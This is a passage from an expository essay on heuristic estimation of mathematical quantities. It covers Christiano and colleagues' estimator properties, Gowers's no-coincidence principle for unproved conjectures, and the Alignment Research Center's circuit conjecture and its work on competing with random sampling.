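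Hearing both sides doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each numerator is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so that it averages 0. If the two sides take turns, the side arguing for a high sum can present a 2 each time, while the other can present only a −1. The estimate then grows without limit, although the true sum is almost certainly finite. Proved bounds don't help either. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1 and show that selective arguments can swing its estimate between nearly −1 and nearly 1 forever.

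Christiano and colleagues answer that the estimate is still a reasonable belief when nobody has selected the arguments to mislead. Otherwise, a reasoner must also consider how someone chose them. If someone looked for the strongest case for a high value and found only a weak one, that is evidence for a low value. A heuristic estimator can't make this inference because it has no information about how people chose the arguments. Christiano and colleagues thought the problem was limited to badly behaved quantities like these sums. They wrote that it would call the entire project into question if it also affected ordinary ones.

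In a consistent theory, nobody can manipulate the proof ratio in this way, but only because it ignores every argument short of a proof.

### Errors that nobody should be able to predict

The 2024 paper adds the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. Iterated estimation requires

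G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example with square roots, the estimate before any proofs is 90, so the best guess at the estimate after the proof about √101 must also be 90. If it were 91, the current estimate should already be 91. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* required the same of the probabilities before and after a search for a proof. A stronger property, error orthogonality, requires that no other estimate based on some or all of the same arguments helps predict the estimate's error.

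Satisfying either property is only weak evidence that an estimator is good. A program might satisfy iterated estimation through a special rule that detects questions about its own later estimates and returns its current estimate. Both properties also involve the estimator's own code, so they don't determine its answers to simple questions.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried requiring errors to average out over a known distribution of problems, an approach close to Kosoy's. They tested it on two problems. They proved that finding an estimator of a simple type for products of related random quantities is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. The formula they got for the permanent, a sum of products of entries in a table of numbers, sometimes gave negative estimates for tables of positive numbers. They concluded that the approach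 was unlikely to succeed.

Iterated estimation doesn't prevent manipulation by selective arguments either, because it covers only arguments fixed in advance, such as the proof about √101. Someone who knows that a presenter will show only plus signs can predict that the estimate will rise.

### Why mathematicians believe unproved statements

Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, describes several kinds of evidence for Goldbach's conjecture. Computer checks are only moderately convincing, since some patterns in number theory first fail at enormous numbers. Stronger evidence is that larger even numbers tend to be sums of two primes in more ways. The best evidence is that the number of ways closely matches the predictions of a random model of the primes. For example, the model predicts that even multiples of 3 have about twice as many ways as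 other even numbers. The model's success in predicting other quantities, such as the number of twin primes, also supports the conjecture.

Every case checked so far fits both Goldbach's conjecture and a rival claim that Gowers invented, which says that powers of 2^1,000,000,000 are the only exceptions. Gowers prefers Goldbach's version because the rival is false if the primes behave as expected, whereas Goldbach's conjecture can be false only through an extraordinary coincidence.

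According to Gowers's no-coincidence principle, such coincidences always have a reason. For instance, e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, less than a trillionth away from a whole number, because it can be written in number theory as 640,320³ + 744 plus some extremely small terms. On this view, "Goldbach's conjecture is probably true" means that there is probably no reason for an exception, since such reasons rarely turn up. In 2023 Gowers used similar grounds to give the Riemann hypothesis, then still open, at least a 90% chance of being true.

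The methods differ in which of this evidence they can use.

| Evidence | Proof ratio in a consistent theory | Logical inductor | Heuristic estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof | Settles the value | Settles the price in the long run | Settles the estimate |
| Checked cases of a universal claim | No effect | Can raise the price | Rule out exceptions only among those cases |
| An argument from the density of primes | No effect | Counts once such arguments have a good record | Counts immediately |
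| Success with similar problems | No effect | Can raise the price | No effect, if the estimator is purely deductive |

The last column reflects a deliberate choice. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in deductive estimators, which work from a quantity's definition and don't generalise from examples. Each method of reasoning can correct the other. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to another fourth power, and for two centuries nobody found an exception. The density argument predicts infinitely many, thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest exception is

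95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

With a³ + b³ = c³, the density argument was wrong and the failed search was the first sign of it.

### Coincidences in circuits

If every coincidence has a reason, then any true statement that looks almost impossible should have an argument that makes it more plausible. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call an estimator sound if arguments can never leave the estimate for a true statement stuck at 0. They also suggest a minimum of ε × 2^(−length of the statement), for a small constant ε, which the estimate for a true statement shouldn't stay below. If the estimates are well calibrated, the expected number of true statements below this minimum is at most ε, because the weights 2^(−length) in a prefix-free code add up to at most 1. The Occam bounds for logical inductors have a similar form.

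The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposed a more precise version in 2025. It concerns reversible circuits with 3n-bit inputs and outputs, in which different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffles its inputs at random, each of these has one chance in 1,024 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of none is about e^(−1,024), or 10^(−445). A circuit that flips every bit does have the property, but for the obvious reason that it turns the final zeros into ones.

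The conjecture is that some fast checking program can recognise all such reasons. The program receives a circuit and a short text of advice, then accepts or rejects. Two conditions must hold:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice need not be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. Only 2^n cases then matter, each with a 2^(−n) chance of violating the property, so the probability that the circuit has the property rises from e^(−2^n) to about 1/e, or 37%. Pointing out the untouched bits should be enough for the program to accept the circuit, even though most circuits of this type lack the property. If the program had to reject every circuit without the property, the advice would amount to a short proof. The conjecture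 would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim in complexity theory that Gowers would find extraordinary if true.

In an earlier version, the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 for every input. That version was too easy, because the program could ignore the advice and test a few random inputs. The Alignment Research Center thinks the current conjecture, if true, is probably independent of standard set theory, since it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Its proof ratio in that theory would then be undefined.

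The Center's newer work compares heuristic estimates with random sampling. Sampling can show how often a circuit outputs 1, but not why, and it is useless for very rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2^(−256) from one of 2^(−512) takes about 2^256 samples. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, describes the Center's "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that whenever sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the quantity's structure can do at least as well.

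In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) refocused on outperforming sampling for the outputs of neural networks, according to its *Competing with sampling*. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* credits this principle with producing many concrete technical problems. On its website, ARC reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling for averages of random products. It has also started a contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its estimates for simple neural networks with random settings. These problems are much narrower than judging a conjecture like Goldbach's, but researchers can check their estimates against a large sample, whereas no sample can show whether a probability for a single conjecture was right.
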